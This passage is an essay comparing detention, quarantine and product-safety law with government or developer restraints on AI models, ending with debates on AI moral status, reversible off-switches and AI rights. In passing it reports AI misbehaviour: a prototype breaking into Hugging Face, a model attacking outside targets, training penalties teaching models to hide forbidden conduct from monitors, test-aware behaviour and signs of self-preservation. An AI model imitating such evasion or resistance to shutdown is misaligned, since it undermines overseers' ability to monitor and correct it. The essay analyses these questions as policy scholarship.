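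The Supreme Court upheld the fine in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, holding that legislators, rather than judges, should decide in the first instance how to protect the public from smallpox. It also repeated that states may pass quarantine laws. Justice John Marshall Harlan gave an example of detention, a much harsher measure than a fine. If a ship had yellow fever aboard during its voyage, officials could hold an apparently healthy passenger until an inspection showed that the danger had passed.

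Harlan also set a limit. In a passage that the Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that judges could intervene if a rule was arbitrary and oppressive in a particular case. A federal court had already intervened in 1900, in *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, after San Francisco sealed off part of Chinatown over fears of plague but enforced the quarantine only against Chinese residents.

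American courts now often demand strong proof. In 2014 the nurse Kaci Hickox came home to Maine after treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. She had no symptoms, and people with Ebola are not contagious until symptoms appear. Maine wanted to keep her away from other people for the rest of the 21-day incubation period, but state law required clear and convincing evidence that this was necessary. A judge found that the state had not provided it. He required only that she accept daily monitoring, coordinate her travel with health officials and report any symptoms, and she never fell ill.

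Quarantine law does not require a bad disposition, because a carrier can infect people without choosing to and good intentions do little to lower that risk. A carrier's willingness to follow instructions still matters. In 1907 New York City confined the cook Mary Mallon after an investigator traced typhoid outbreaks to households where she had worked. Mallon felt healthy and did not believe she carried the disease. The city released her in 1910 on her promise to stop cooking. In 1915 officials found her cooking under a false name at a maternity hospital where about 25 people had caught typhoid, and they confined her until she died in 1938. The city first detained her for what she carried, but by the second confinement it also had evidence that milder measures would not work.

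European law makes this second point part of the test. The European Court of Human Rights' *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) concerned Eie Enhorn, who learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had unknowingly infected a young man. A medical officer instructed him to tell sexual partners about the infection, use condoms, avoid drinking enough to impair his judgment and keep his appointments. When he missed five appointments in two months, a Swedish court ordered him into isolation in a hospital. The law allowed this if an infected person would not voluntarily take the necessary precautions, or if there was reasonable cause to think he was ignoring his instructions and creating a manifest risk. The Swedish courts kept the order in force for almost seven years, though Enhorn ran away so often that he spent only about a year and a half in the hospital.

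The European judges asked whether the spread of the disease endangered public health or safety, and whether the authorities had considered milder measures and found them insufficient, so that detention was a last resort. Neither question concerns the carrier's character or mental health, unlike the conditions in *Winterwerp*.

HIV clearly met the first condition. Sweden failed the second because it could not name any milder measure it had considered during those seven years. There was also no evidence that Enhorn had infected anybody, or even had sex, while he was at large. The judges unanimously found a violation and awarded him €12,000. According to the Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*, the World Health Organization similarly considers forced isolation for drug-resistant tuberculosis justified only after all voluntary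 measures have failed.

Judge Jean-Paul Costa agreed with the result but would have given different reasons. He asked why Sweden had left Enhorn at large for more than three-quarters of the period if he was so dangerous. Costa would accept isolation only for limited periods and only for curable diseases that people spread unintentionally. He noted that a French court had just sentenced someone to six years in prison for deliberately transmitting the virus. He saw bad intent as a reason to prosecute, and its absence as part of what makes quarantine acceptable.

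### If the state may confine carriers, may it confine dangerous people?

In 1979 the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman used quarantine to challenge the usual objection to preventive detention, that it fails to respect people as moral agents. Most people accept that the state may confine carriers of an infectious disease to protect others, even though the carriers are blameless. If quarantine is compatible with respecting carriers as moral agents, then confining equally dangerous people seems compatible with respecting them too.

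*On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (Schoeman, 1981 reprint) sets conditions for detaining people because they are dangerous. The state would need a valid measure of the threat each person posed, and it would have to reassess detainees often and release them once the threat had passed. Detention would be civil, which Schoeman thought would spare people the stigma of a criminal record. He did not recommend adopting such a system, because of the practical and legal problems at the time.

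One reply is that a likely offender can still decide not to offend. The philosopher Denise Meyerson argues that a person with a highly infectious disease has no such choice about spreading it, so quarantine does not treat someone who could choose differently as a predictable object. The legal scholar Michael Louis Corrado also thinks that a person's freedom to choose rules out a simple right to detain them, though he is drawn to the opposing view that detention is sometimes the only solution to a grave social problem.

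Douglas, in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, quotes Meyerson's argument and rejects it. He compares quarantine with the detention of offenders who have already served the punishment they deserved. If respect means never treating people as one would treat dangerous animals, he argues, then a highway crash barrier is disrespectful, because it would stop animals in the same way. If respect depends on how the state treats someone overall, then the state can detain an offender respectfully by also offering therapy that appeals to reason. Detention may imply that the offender responds less well to moral reasons than most people do, but so does ordinary punishment.

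The crash barrier is a poor comparison because it only stops drivers from doing something they have no right to do, while detention also stops a person from going to work, seeing friends and doing other lawful things. Douglas's argument about desert is more convincing. Critics object that preventive detention imposes suffering the offender does not deserve, but quarantined people do not deserve their confinement either, so critics who accept quarantine need another objection.

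Douglas argues only that preventive detention is not worse than quarantine in every case, and leaves open whether it is usually worse. It probably is, for practical reasons. A laboratory can test for typhoid, while most people whom the standard tools rate as likely to be violent do not go on to commit violence. Mistakes in quarantine are also easier to correct. Someone exposed to Ebola can be released after 21 days without symptoms, but three weeks of good behavior in detention shows very little about what a detainee would do outside.

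Enhorn's case falls between the two, because HIV usually spreads through choices. If the objection from choice is sound, it also counts against isolating people like him, and the requirement that isolation be a last resort is then especially important.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have turned Schoeman's comparison into a theory of criminal justice called the "quarantine model" (described in *Comments on Gregg Caruso’s Rejecting Retributivism*, 2023). They think the state may incapacitate criminals to protect the public, just as it may isolate carriers of a disease, without claiming that criminals deserve to suffer. Their model also limits the state to the least restrictive measure that will avert a serious threat, so it would free many people who are now in prison.

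### Pretrial detention

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows American federal judges to jail some defendants before trial because they are dangerous, even if they are sure to turn up in court. The prosecutor must have probable cause for a serious charge, such as a violent crime or a major drug offense, and must show at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. The defendant can have a lawyer and question witnesses at the hearing. The judge must give written reasons for jailing the defendant, who can appeal at once.

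In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this law by six votes to three. Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Vincent Cafaro as one of its captains. Wiretaps suggested that both took part in violent conspiracies, and two witnesses were ready to testify that Salerno had joined murder plots. The trial judge reasoned that the family's illegal businesses needed constant attention, so its leaders would carry on as usual if he released them.

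The majority held that the detention was regulation rather than punishment, because Congress wanted to prevent crime and had kept the measure proportionate. The law applied only to people charged with the most serious crimes, and a separate speedy-trial statute limited how long they could be held. The law did not require proof of a mental disorder. The charge and the time limit took the place of that proof, as the Court later confirmed in *Foucha*.

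Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that if a jury acquitted a dangerous defendant, the government would have to release him, because it may not imprison people for crimes they have not committed. The law also presumes him innocent before trial, so Marshall did not see how an unproven charge could justify holding him then. Marshall also noted that the government agreed to release Cafaro once he became an informant, which meant that either Cafaro was no longer dangerous or the government found him more useful outside jail.

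Justice John Paul Stevens reached the same result from the opposite starting point. He thought the government could briefly detain someone who was virtually certain to kill a group of people. If the danger is great enough, he argued, it justifies detention whether or not the person has been charged, convicted or acquitted.

In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson argues for a "parity principle", under which the state has no more right to restrain a defendant than an equally dangerous person who hasn't been charged. She imagines a motor vehicle office that checks visitors' criminal records and jails everyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object. Yet a Florida risk tool classed defendants as high risk at the same 16%. In one study of a tool used in many other states, 8.6% of the defendants flagged as high risk for violence were arrested on a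 violent charge within six months.

The economist and law professor Megan Stevenson reports on the University of Virginia School of Law podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7* that the median respondent to a survey considered a month in jail as bad as being the victim of a serious assault. By that rough measure, six months in jail does as much harm as six serious assaults. If each violent arrest represents one serious assault, detaining a defendant with an 8.6% risk of such an arrest prevents 0.086 of an assault on average, so the harm is about 70 times the benefit. Arrest figures miss many crimes, but even if each arrest represented ten serious assaults, detention would do about seven times as much harm as it prevented.

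Mayson accepts that a charge can be evidence of danger, but a risk score already takes it into account. She also accepts special restraints to stop defendants from fleeing or threatening witnesses, because the courts could not function otherwise. But she objects to using a charge to justify detaining someone to prevent unrelated future crimes. Some scholars reply that defendants are probably guilty and so have a weaker claim to liberty. Mayson answers that fewer than 70% of felony arrests lead to a conviction, and that treating defendants as guilty before trial undermines the purpose of the trial.

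The best remaining defence of *Salerno* is practical. A charge limits whom the state may consider detaining, and a trial provides an end date. Without a charge requirement, officials could screen everyone who renews a driver's license. These are good reasons for a legislature to require a charge, but they do not justify making a defendant bear a risk of wrongful detention that other people would find intolerable. Mayson's principle does not settle whether the state should detain fewer defendants or more people who have not been charged. She draws on existing law to suggest that the threshold for detention should be at least a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months.

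### Tame elephants and banned dogs

In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), the judge, Patrick Devlin, held a London circus liable for an injury caused by its elephant Bullu. He accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but ruled that the circus was liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. Bullu had chased a small dog that barked at it, knocking down a booth and injuring a performer inside. Devlin observed that if someone had a heart attack on finding an escaped tiger on the bed, the tiger's friendly intentions would not matter.

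Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species must pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful and the animal had always been gentle. A species is dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Isles and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The main exceptions to liability are for victims who were entirely at fault or who accepted the risk.

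For other species, a victim must usually prove three things:

- The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- This was due to a characteristic that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

The second condition is looser than a requirement of bad disposition, and a keeper can be liable for an entirely normal animal. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses, which broke out of their field and ran into a car on a main road. Any horse might bolt if frightened enough. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held the keepers liable by three votes to two, because horses behave this way only in particular circumstances and the keepers knew it.

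Strict liability is easier to justify than detention because it only decides who pays for the harm. Someone who keeps an elephant chose to bring it near the public and can buy insurance, whereas the victim had no say. Strict liability also means courts don't have to judge the elephant's temperament.

The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 goes further and bans certain types of dog. It originally covered the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and ministers soon added two more. The government added a fifth, the XL Bully, at the end of 2023, after a series of fatal attacks. Type depends on physical characteristics rather than pedigree, so a mongrel can qualify. If the prosecution alleges that a dog belongs to a banned type, the court presumes that it does unless the owner shows otherwise.

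At first, courts had to order the destruction of nearly every illegally kept dog of these types. Since 1997 they have been able to spare a dog that would not endanger the public, usually on condition that the owner has it neutered, insures it, and keeps it muzzled and on a lead in public. The court must now consider the dog's temperament and past behavior and whether the owner is a fit person to keep it. Good conduct can therefore save a banned dog, but the owner has to prove that conduct in court.

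The same Act punishes the owner of any dog that is dangerously out of control, whatever its type. The prosecution must show that the dog injured someone or gave people reasonable grounds to fear that it would. A court can then order the owner to control the dog, for example with a muzzle, or order that the dog be destroyed. Liability under this part of the Act depends on the individual dog's behaviour, but it often arises only after the dog has bitten or frightened someone.

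The evidence that type bans reduce bites is weak. Klaassen and colleagues (1996) compared an emergency department's patients before the 1991 Act and two years later, and found no meaningful change in dog bites. Nilson and colleagues (2018) studied 2,622 bites treated in Odense before and after Denmark banned 13 breeds in 2010, and also found no effect. Tulloch and colleagues report that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15 in 2018. Admissions might have risen even more without the ban, so the rise does not prove that the ban failed.

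Some results are more favorable. Raghavan and colleagues (2013) compared Winnipeg, which banned pit bulls in 1990, with Brandon, a nearby city that did not. Winnipeg's rate of hospital admissions for dog bites was 29% higher than Brandon's before the ban and 10% higher afterwards. In Catalonia, admissions fell by 38% in about a decade after stricter rules came in. Those rules listed certain breeds, but they also required licenses for owners and covered individual dogs with a history of aggression, so it is impossible to tell how much the breed list contributed.

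A ban's effect is hard to see in bite counts. If the banned dogs cause 5% of bites, removing all of them cuts bites by at most 5%, and by less if their owners buy other powerful dogs. A hospital that treats 400 bites a year would treat at most 20 fewer, and its annual count can easily vary by that much through chance alone. The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that bans reduce bites much overall. They are weaker evidence about deaths, which are too rare for most studies to measure and were the main reason for banning the XL Bully.

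### Pathogens and the people who handle them

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from an American supplier. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting himself in the order. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. Congress extended the rules to possession after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001.

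The government keeps a list of "select agents", which includes anthrax, plague and the Ebola virus. Officials choose them by how badly they harm people, how contagious they are, how they spread, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. (The Department of Agriculture uses similar criteria for threats to animals and plants.) A laboratory must register before it may hold a listed agent, and must meet standards for safety, security and record-keeping, even if no one has shown that it has ever been careless.

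The rules also consider disposition, but only in the people involved. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law excludes people under indictment for or convicted of a serious crime, fugitives, unlawful drug users and several other groups. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff are suitable and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble. These checks have limits. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years, sent the anthrax letters, although he died before any trial.

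Officials can exempt a weakened strain if it poses no severe threat. This keeps the rules from blocking useful research, but a strain that is harmless to most people may still harm some. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after an infection with a weakened, exempt strain of plague. The strain was poor at getting iron from its host, and Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that left too much iron in his body.

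### New drugs

In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The law did not require the company to test the product first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object.

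That system faced a test in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly rejected the evidence of safety as inadequate. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, which doctors elsewhere reported only in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, few of them in the United States, though the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors there, supposedly for research.

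If Frances Kelsey had needed proof of harm to block thalidomide, she would have had to let it through. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug and have had to show that it works. The agency must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. Uncertainty therefore counts against the maker, which has the drug, the data and the profits, and can run more trials.

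In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but patients who might have benefited from the others had to wait or go without.

The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a particular use, which is why it approves highly toxic cancer treatments. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply the drug, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

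## Do these comparisons hold for an AI model?

Critics of withholding can turn detention law into an argument about AI models:

1. A forecast of harm justifies coercion only together with something more than dangerousness.
2. Withholding a model because of its capabilities is coercion based on a forecast of harm.
3. Withholding therefore needs something more, such as evidence of a harmful disposition.

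The conclusion follows only if "coercion" means the same thing throughout. If the word covers every legal restriction, the law often permits coercion because of a possible danger alone. American law, for example, bars a company from selling a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe. If coercion means locking up a responsible adult, the law does usually require more, but withholding a model doesn't lock anyone up.

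Even if both premises are true, they support a weaker conclusion than the critics want. Courts have accepted several different facts as the required "something more", including a mental disorder, a serious criminal charge and an infection. An infection is not evidence of how a person tends to behave. By the same logic, a government could meet the requirement without addressing the model's disposition, for instance by proving that attackers can get past its safeguards.

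### Ability is not what courts mean by dangerousness

When a court calls a man dangerous, it means that he is likely to attack somebody, not just that he is strong enough to. In the cases of Terry Foucha and Leroy Hendricks, the evidence of danger was about fights, past crimes and urges. Dangerousness in detention law is therefore already a judgment about disposition, and detention requires the additional condition as well. Capability evidence about an AI model is more like evidence that a chemist could make nerve gas or that a locksmith can open any door, and no court would detain either of them for that.

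Taken literally, the comparison with detention cases leads to a stricter rule than the disposition rule. A developer would have to show that its model could do harm, tended to do it, and had something like a mental disorder. It could not withhold a model that regularly attacked strangers' computers if the model had nothing like a disorder. That would be absurd for a product, so the detention cases must depend on something about people that doesn't automatically apply to software.

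The law leaves the chemist free because she decides how to use her skill, because the threat of prison gives her a reason not to misuse it, and because detention would take away her life outside. AI models differ from her on each of these points and on a few others.

### Who bears the burden?

A detained person loses work, family life and reputation. When a developer withholds a model, the developer loses sales and the public loses a useful tool, but the law does not recognize any loss to the model. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) points out that machines are by default property, which their owners may use and discard as they wish.

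Companies and users have rights too, and the encryption dispute of the 1990s suggests that American judges might demand published standards and prompt review before officials block software. But drug law regularly prevents companies from selling their products. Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly confining a person. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the day after the government lifted its order, but Kenneth Donaldson could not recover the 15 years he spent in a Florida hospital.

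A developer that withholds its own model does not coerce anyone. When Anthropic declined to sell Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026, it acted like a chemical company that refuses to sell poison to strangers. The argument from detention law can therefore apply at most to government orders like the one against Fable 5.

### The user can supply the intent

A well-meaning chemist will refuse to make nerve gas for a stranger. A model may also refuse to help, but millions of strangers can ask it as often as they like and under many pretexts, and a few may get its help.

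Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, argue for restricting AI capabilities because users may misuse them. They think restrictions are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Their test doesn't require the model itself to have a harmful tendency. They also warn that restrictions can reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

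A large number of users also makes one kind of forecast much more reliable than the forecasts about individuals in detention cases. Suppose, as before, that one user in a million intends a serious attack. Anyone who predicted that a particular user was an attacker would almost certainly be wrong. But if 10 million people use the model, the chance that at least one of them is an attacker is

> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000

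which is more than 99.99%.

If the developer screened those 10 million users with the 90% accurate test from the detention example, it would flag nine of the ten attackers and about a million harmless people. By withholding the model, the developer avoids guessing who the attackers are but turns away all the harmless users. Detaining all those harmless people would be indefensible, but declining to sell them a product is much easier to defend.

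This forecast says only that attackers exist, not that they would get past the safeguards or do much damage.

### One decision for every copy

Kansas had to decide separately whether to commit Leroy Hendricks and Michael Crane, but a developer makes one decision about a set of weights that may run as thousands of copies. A mistake in that decision therefore affects every copy at once.

Suppose each decision to release has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake. A state that releases 100 people should expect to release one dangerous person, and it has about a 37% chance of making no mistake. A developer that releases one model to run as 100 copies has a 99% chance of making no mistake and a 1% chance of releasing 100 dangerous copies. The expected number of dangerous releases is the same, but the developer is far more likely to release 100 at once. That is a reason for extra caution if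 100 simultaneous failures would do more than 100 times the damage of one, as they might in an attack on a power grid.

Copies also make it harder to apply theories about how people become criminals. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI, considers the theory that people learn crime from those close to them. AI agents that seem to learn misconduct from one another may instead be reacting alike to the same situation because they are instances of the same model.

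Copies make testing easier, though. Testers can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times to see how often it does something dangerous, which nobody could do with Foucha. Results from one copy apply to the others until the developer changes the model, although a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.

### A withheld model can keep working

Withholding is a milder restraint than detention because the developer may still use the model. For the same reason, the disposition rule requires evidence that supports a different measure. If a model attacks people unasked, it makes little sense to keep it from the public while giving it free access to the company's servers. Evidence of a bad disposition calls for sealing the model off or shutting it down, as OpenAI did in July with the research prototype that had broken into Hugging Face. Withholding works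 best against malicious users, and for them the relevant evidence is what the model could help them do.

### Would punishment guide a model?

A model seems to belong with the people Slobogin counts as undeterrable, since it has no money to lose and cannot serve a prison sentence.

The nearest thing to punishment for an AI model is a penalty during training. *Deviant Machines* compares this with restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to a sanction by changing how they offend instead of stopping. Experiments have shown that training penalties can similarly make a model's forbidden conduct harder to see without eliminating it, though it is unknown whether the cause is the same in machines and people. A penalty may therefore teach a model to evade detection unless developers keep the signals they penalize separate from the signals they monitor.

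An important reason for leaving responsible adults alone is that punishment can guide their behavior. If punishment can't reliably guide a model, that reason doesn't apply to it, and the model has the feature that Slobogin thinks permits commitment.

The answer is less clear under Stephen Morse's version of the rule, which depends on whether someone can respond to reasons. Models can in some sense. In AISI's tests, clearer instructions nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets. A defender of the disposition rule could say that a model that follows clear rules so well deserves the trust the law gives a responsible adult. But the law trusts adults partly because they answer for what they do, and so far only a model's developers and users can answer for what it does.

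The state can also threaten to prosecute people who misuse a model. This deters some of them, but a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from an American prosecutor, and a conviction after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

Developers can also change a model's disposition directly. They can retrain it, repeat the same tests and go back to the earlier version if the result is worse, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. A bad disposition is therefore a reason to retrain a model before release, but it justifies withholding the model for long only if retraining fails or the tests can't confirm that it worked. Retraining helps less against malicious users, because the model usually keeps the ability they want.

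### What carries over from detention law

Some of detention law's protections still make sense for models, because officials can make mistakes or abuse their power whatever they are restraining.

In *Addington*, the Supreme Court set how certain a court must be before it commits a patient. A government that blocks a model should also say beforehand what it has to show and how strong its evidence must be. The standard could be lower than *Addington*'s "clear and convincing", since the company loses only sales and the public loses only a product. But a company can't argue against a standard it hasn't seen, and the American threshold for "covered frontier models" depends on a classified test.

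The requirement to use the least restrictive means also applies to AI models. Sweden lost the case about Eie Enhorn's isolation because it could not name a milder measure it had considered. An official who orders a worldwide shutdown should at least be able to explain why repairing a filter or limiting access would not have been enough.

Periodic review may matter even more for models than for people. Under *Winterwerp*, a state may confine a patient only as long as the disorder lasts, so reviewers look mainly at the patient. The danger from a model can pass without any change in the model, for instance if software makers fix the flaws it could exploit or if equally capable models are already available to everyone. Reviewers of a model therefore have to look at the outside world too.

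Finally, whoever imposes a restraint should work on a remedy. Janus argued that civil commitment is allowed weaker safeguards than criminal law because the state offers treatment. For a model, the remedy is usually better filters, which only the developer can build. But one official said that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. On that reasoning, the government had to provide the remedy, and Anthropic could have asked for a deadline.

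### Emma and the innocent scientists

The argument so far assumes that a model has no interests of its own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, explore what would follow if some systems had them. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds Emma in 2080. Emma is a computer emulation of a human brain, based on scans of thousands of volunteers. By the time she is ready for release, there is strong scientific evidence that she is conscious, and her abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult.

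OpenMind makes Emma safe with methods much like those developers use or propose today. It watches her constantly and tricks her into believing she has escaped, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, OpenMind erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It deletes many copies of her. One stage takes just under two years, or about 10 million years from her point of view.

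Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, confinement and stunting, which means limiting her abilities for reasons that don't benefit her. On this view, a developer might wrong such a system more by making it less capable so that it can be released safely than by withholding it.

Bradley and Saad come closest to the question of capability evidence when they discuss destroying Emma. OpenMind might claim that it deletes copies of her in self-defence. They reply that she poses no immediate and significant threat, and that destroying her is like assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could lead to catastrophe if misused. They grant that Emma may be much more dangerous than an ordinary person, but argue that OpenMind can hardly plead self-defence because it created her knowing this.

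The comparison is convincing about deletion. If Emma has the moral status of a person, her capabilities alone cannot justify killing her. The comparison is less convincing about milder measures. Bradley and Saad also argue that Emma's confinement wrongs her because she is innocent, but quarantine confines innocent people too, and most people accept it when it is brief and necessary. OpenMind's responsibility for the danger doesn't rule out confinement either. If a careless laboratory infected one of its workers with plague, the public could still ask for the worker's isolation, but the laboratory would owe the worker a great deal in return because it was at fault.

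Non-release is not among the ten wrongs. Bradley and Saad count release as a danger to Emma because it exposes her to armies, totalitarian regimes and sadistic customers. Keeping her from the public might protect her, but it would not excuse what OpenMind does to her in private.

They conclude that making Emma safe needs a very strong justification, not that it is always wrong. They are skeptical of the reply that mistreating her is the lesser evil, because people have often excused atrocities against outsiders this way. Their suggestions include a global moratorium on more advanced systems or, as more feasible steps, bans on certain designs, research into AI consciousness, and a tax that rises with a system's signs of moral status and the harshness of its treatment.

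### How much does a small chance of moral status matter?

Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has interests that count morally. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests compare with a human's would call for a justification. Schwitzgebel considers a system that costs $10 a month to run and has a 15% chance of being a person. He argues that deleting it to save the money is like rolling a die to get a Disney subscription when somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on 1.

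But Schwitzgebel doesn't think it is safe to grant full rights whenever there is doubt. People would then have to sacrifice real human interests for machines that may have none, and might be unable to turn off a dangerous machine. Even a safety test in an artificial environment could violate the rights of a system that is a person, because the test relies on deception.

There is also no agreement on what would give a system moral status. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some current systems have wellbeing, and that it would be wrong to lower it without an offsetting benefit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think a system could be a person without feelings if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, but they don't believe current systems have these capacities. They add that a person who could split into copies,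 merge them and restore an earlier version would have claims very different from a human's. So even if some models were persons, nobody could apply human detention law to them unchanged.

These doubts matter more for some measures than for others.

| Measure | What the developer does | What a system with moral status might lose | Nearest human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-release | Keeps the model from the public but may still use it | Opportunities outside the company | Keeping a scientist out of a secure laboratory |
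| Confinement | Runs the model only in a sealed environment | Freedom of action and contact | Quarantine |
| Suspension | Stops the model and saves its weights and current state | Time, and whatever changes meanwhile | Dreamless sleep |
| Deletion | Destroys the weights and every copy | Existence | Killing |

It would be terrible to risk a 15% chance of killing somebody for the sake of $10 a month, but a 15% chance of keeping somebody out of a secure laboratory is a fairly small sacrifice for preventing a large cyberattack.

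### A reversible off-switch

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask whether American law could still require an off-switch if some future AI systems were legal persons. They conclude that it could, provided the switch is reversible. They don't think today's language models qualify as legal persons, and they don't advocate building systems that would.

They assume that an AI person would have a fundamental right to go on existing. Suspension respects that right, they argue, because the system can later resume where it stopped. It restricts only liberty, a lesser right that the law already limits through commitment, quarantine and pretrial detention. They sketch a procedure based on these:

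1. A trusted monitoring AI, which is not itself a person, watches for set indicators of risk. AI persons also promise to report any dangerous goals or behavior that they notice in themselves.
2. If the monitor finds the indicators, it suspends the system at once.
3. A board of humans and AI persons hears the case while an agent speaks for the suspended system.
4. The board either restores the system or keeps it suspended, subject to appeal.
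5. At regular reviews, the government has to justify any further suspension. It might have to show that no recent alignment technique would solve the problem without harming the system's autonomy, and to pay for research into a remedy.

Courts would treat retraining as the counterpart of compulsory psychiatric treatment and give it the closest scrutiny. Deletion would be possible only after a trial for serious harm, under the same standards as a death penalty.

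Alexander and Simon keep all four protections that carry over from detention law. But their triggers include dangerous goals and behavior, and their reviewers check for a flaw in the system's alignment. A system that is very good at hacking but behaves well has no dangerous goal to report and no alignment flaw for retraining to correct. Lawmakers could add capability to the indicators of risk, much as quarantine law relies on infection. But if the danger comes from users, controlling who may use the system would usually be milder than suspending it.

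Alexander and Simon admit that predicting which systems are dangerous may be the most controversial part of their proposal. They are reassured by precedents such as recidivism scores, no-fly lists and the laws under which Kansas confined Hendricks. These precedents are weak support because they show that American law has tolerated such forecasts, not that the forecasts are accurate.

A better defence is that suspension costs little. If *p* is the chance that a system will do serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is the cost of the restraint to the system, then the restraint prevents more harm than it does when

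> *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm, deletion costs the system 1,000 units and a month's suspension costs it 1. Deletion would then need a risk above 10%, while suspension would need only a risk above 1 in 10,000. This resembles Slobogin's rule that a longer detention requires a higher risk. (It treats a system's interests as something to trade against other people's safety, which a believer in strong rights would reject.)

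Suspension may be worse for the system than Alexander and Simon suggest. They compare suspension to dreamless sleep and say that the system gives up no future opportunities. But someone who slept for 30 years would wake to find their projects abandoned and their friends old or dead. Alexander and Simon accept that permanent suspension would amount to deletion, which is why they insist on reviews.

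### The case against rights for AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is the best-known opponent of legal rights for AI. He called demands for such rights a huge mistake in an interview at the end of 2025. The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate* reports him as saying that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He compared granting them to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. According to Tech Digest's *AI showing signs of self-preservation* (2025), he also fears that people who become attached to chatbots will make bad decisions based on a mere feeling that the machines are conscious.

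In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino recommended making AI systems more like tools and less like conscious agents, at least for now (summarized in Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*). Bengio's case doesn't depend on conscious machines being impossible. Alexander and Simon note that he and Simon helped write a 2023 study that found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness.

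Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to today's most advanced systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They think human-like rights require consciousness, which current neural networks probably lack. They also think that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that this problem grows as developers run their systems as swarms. Alexander and Simon also list Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among the opponents, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that he would consider rights if he saw evidence that models were conscious.

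Bengio's statement is too strong as a claim about law. New York confined Mary Mallon even though she had rights. Alexander and Simon, writing partly in reply to Bengio, describe a scheme in which the monitor acts first and a hearing follows.

His worry is stronger as a practical matter. If a million copies of a model each had a right to a one-hour hearing, the hearings would take about 500 years of full-time work. Alexander and Simon can answer that a short-lived copy of a language model lacks the persistent identity that personhood requires. That answer limits the problem to longer-lasting systems, but developers might build a great many of those too.

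Other replies to Bengio concern safety. Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute, which promotes moral rights for all sentient beings, argued that humans cannot coexist safely with digital minds through coercion and control. Infobae's *Pionero de la IA advierte sobre el peligro de darle derechos* (2025) adds that Anthis thinks AI could be given too many rights as well as too few. Alexander and Simon similarly argue that if a system cares about its future, a credible promise to switch it back on means it loses less by accepting suspension, perhaps less than it would by resisting.

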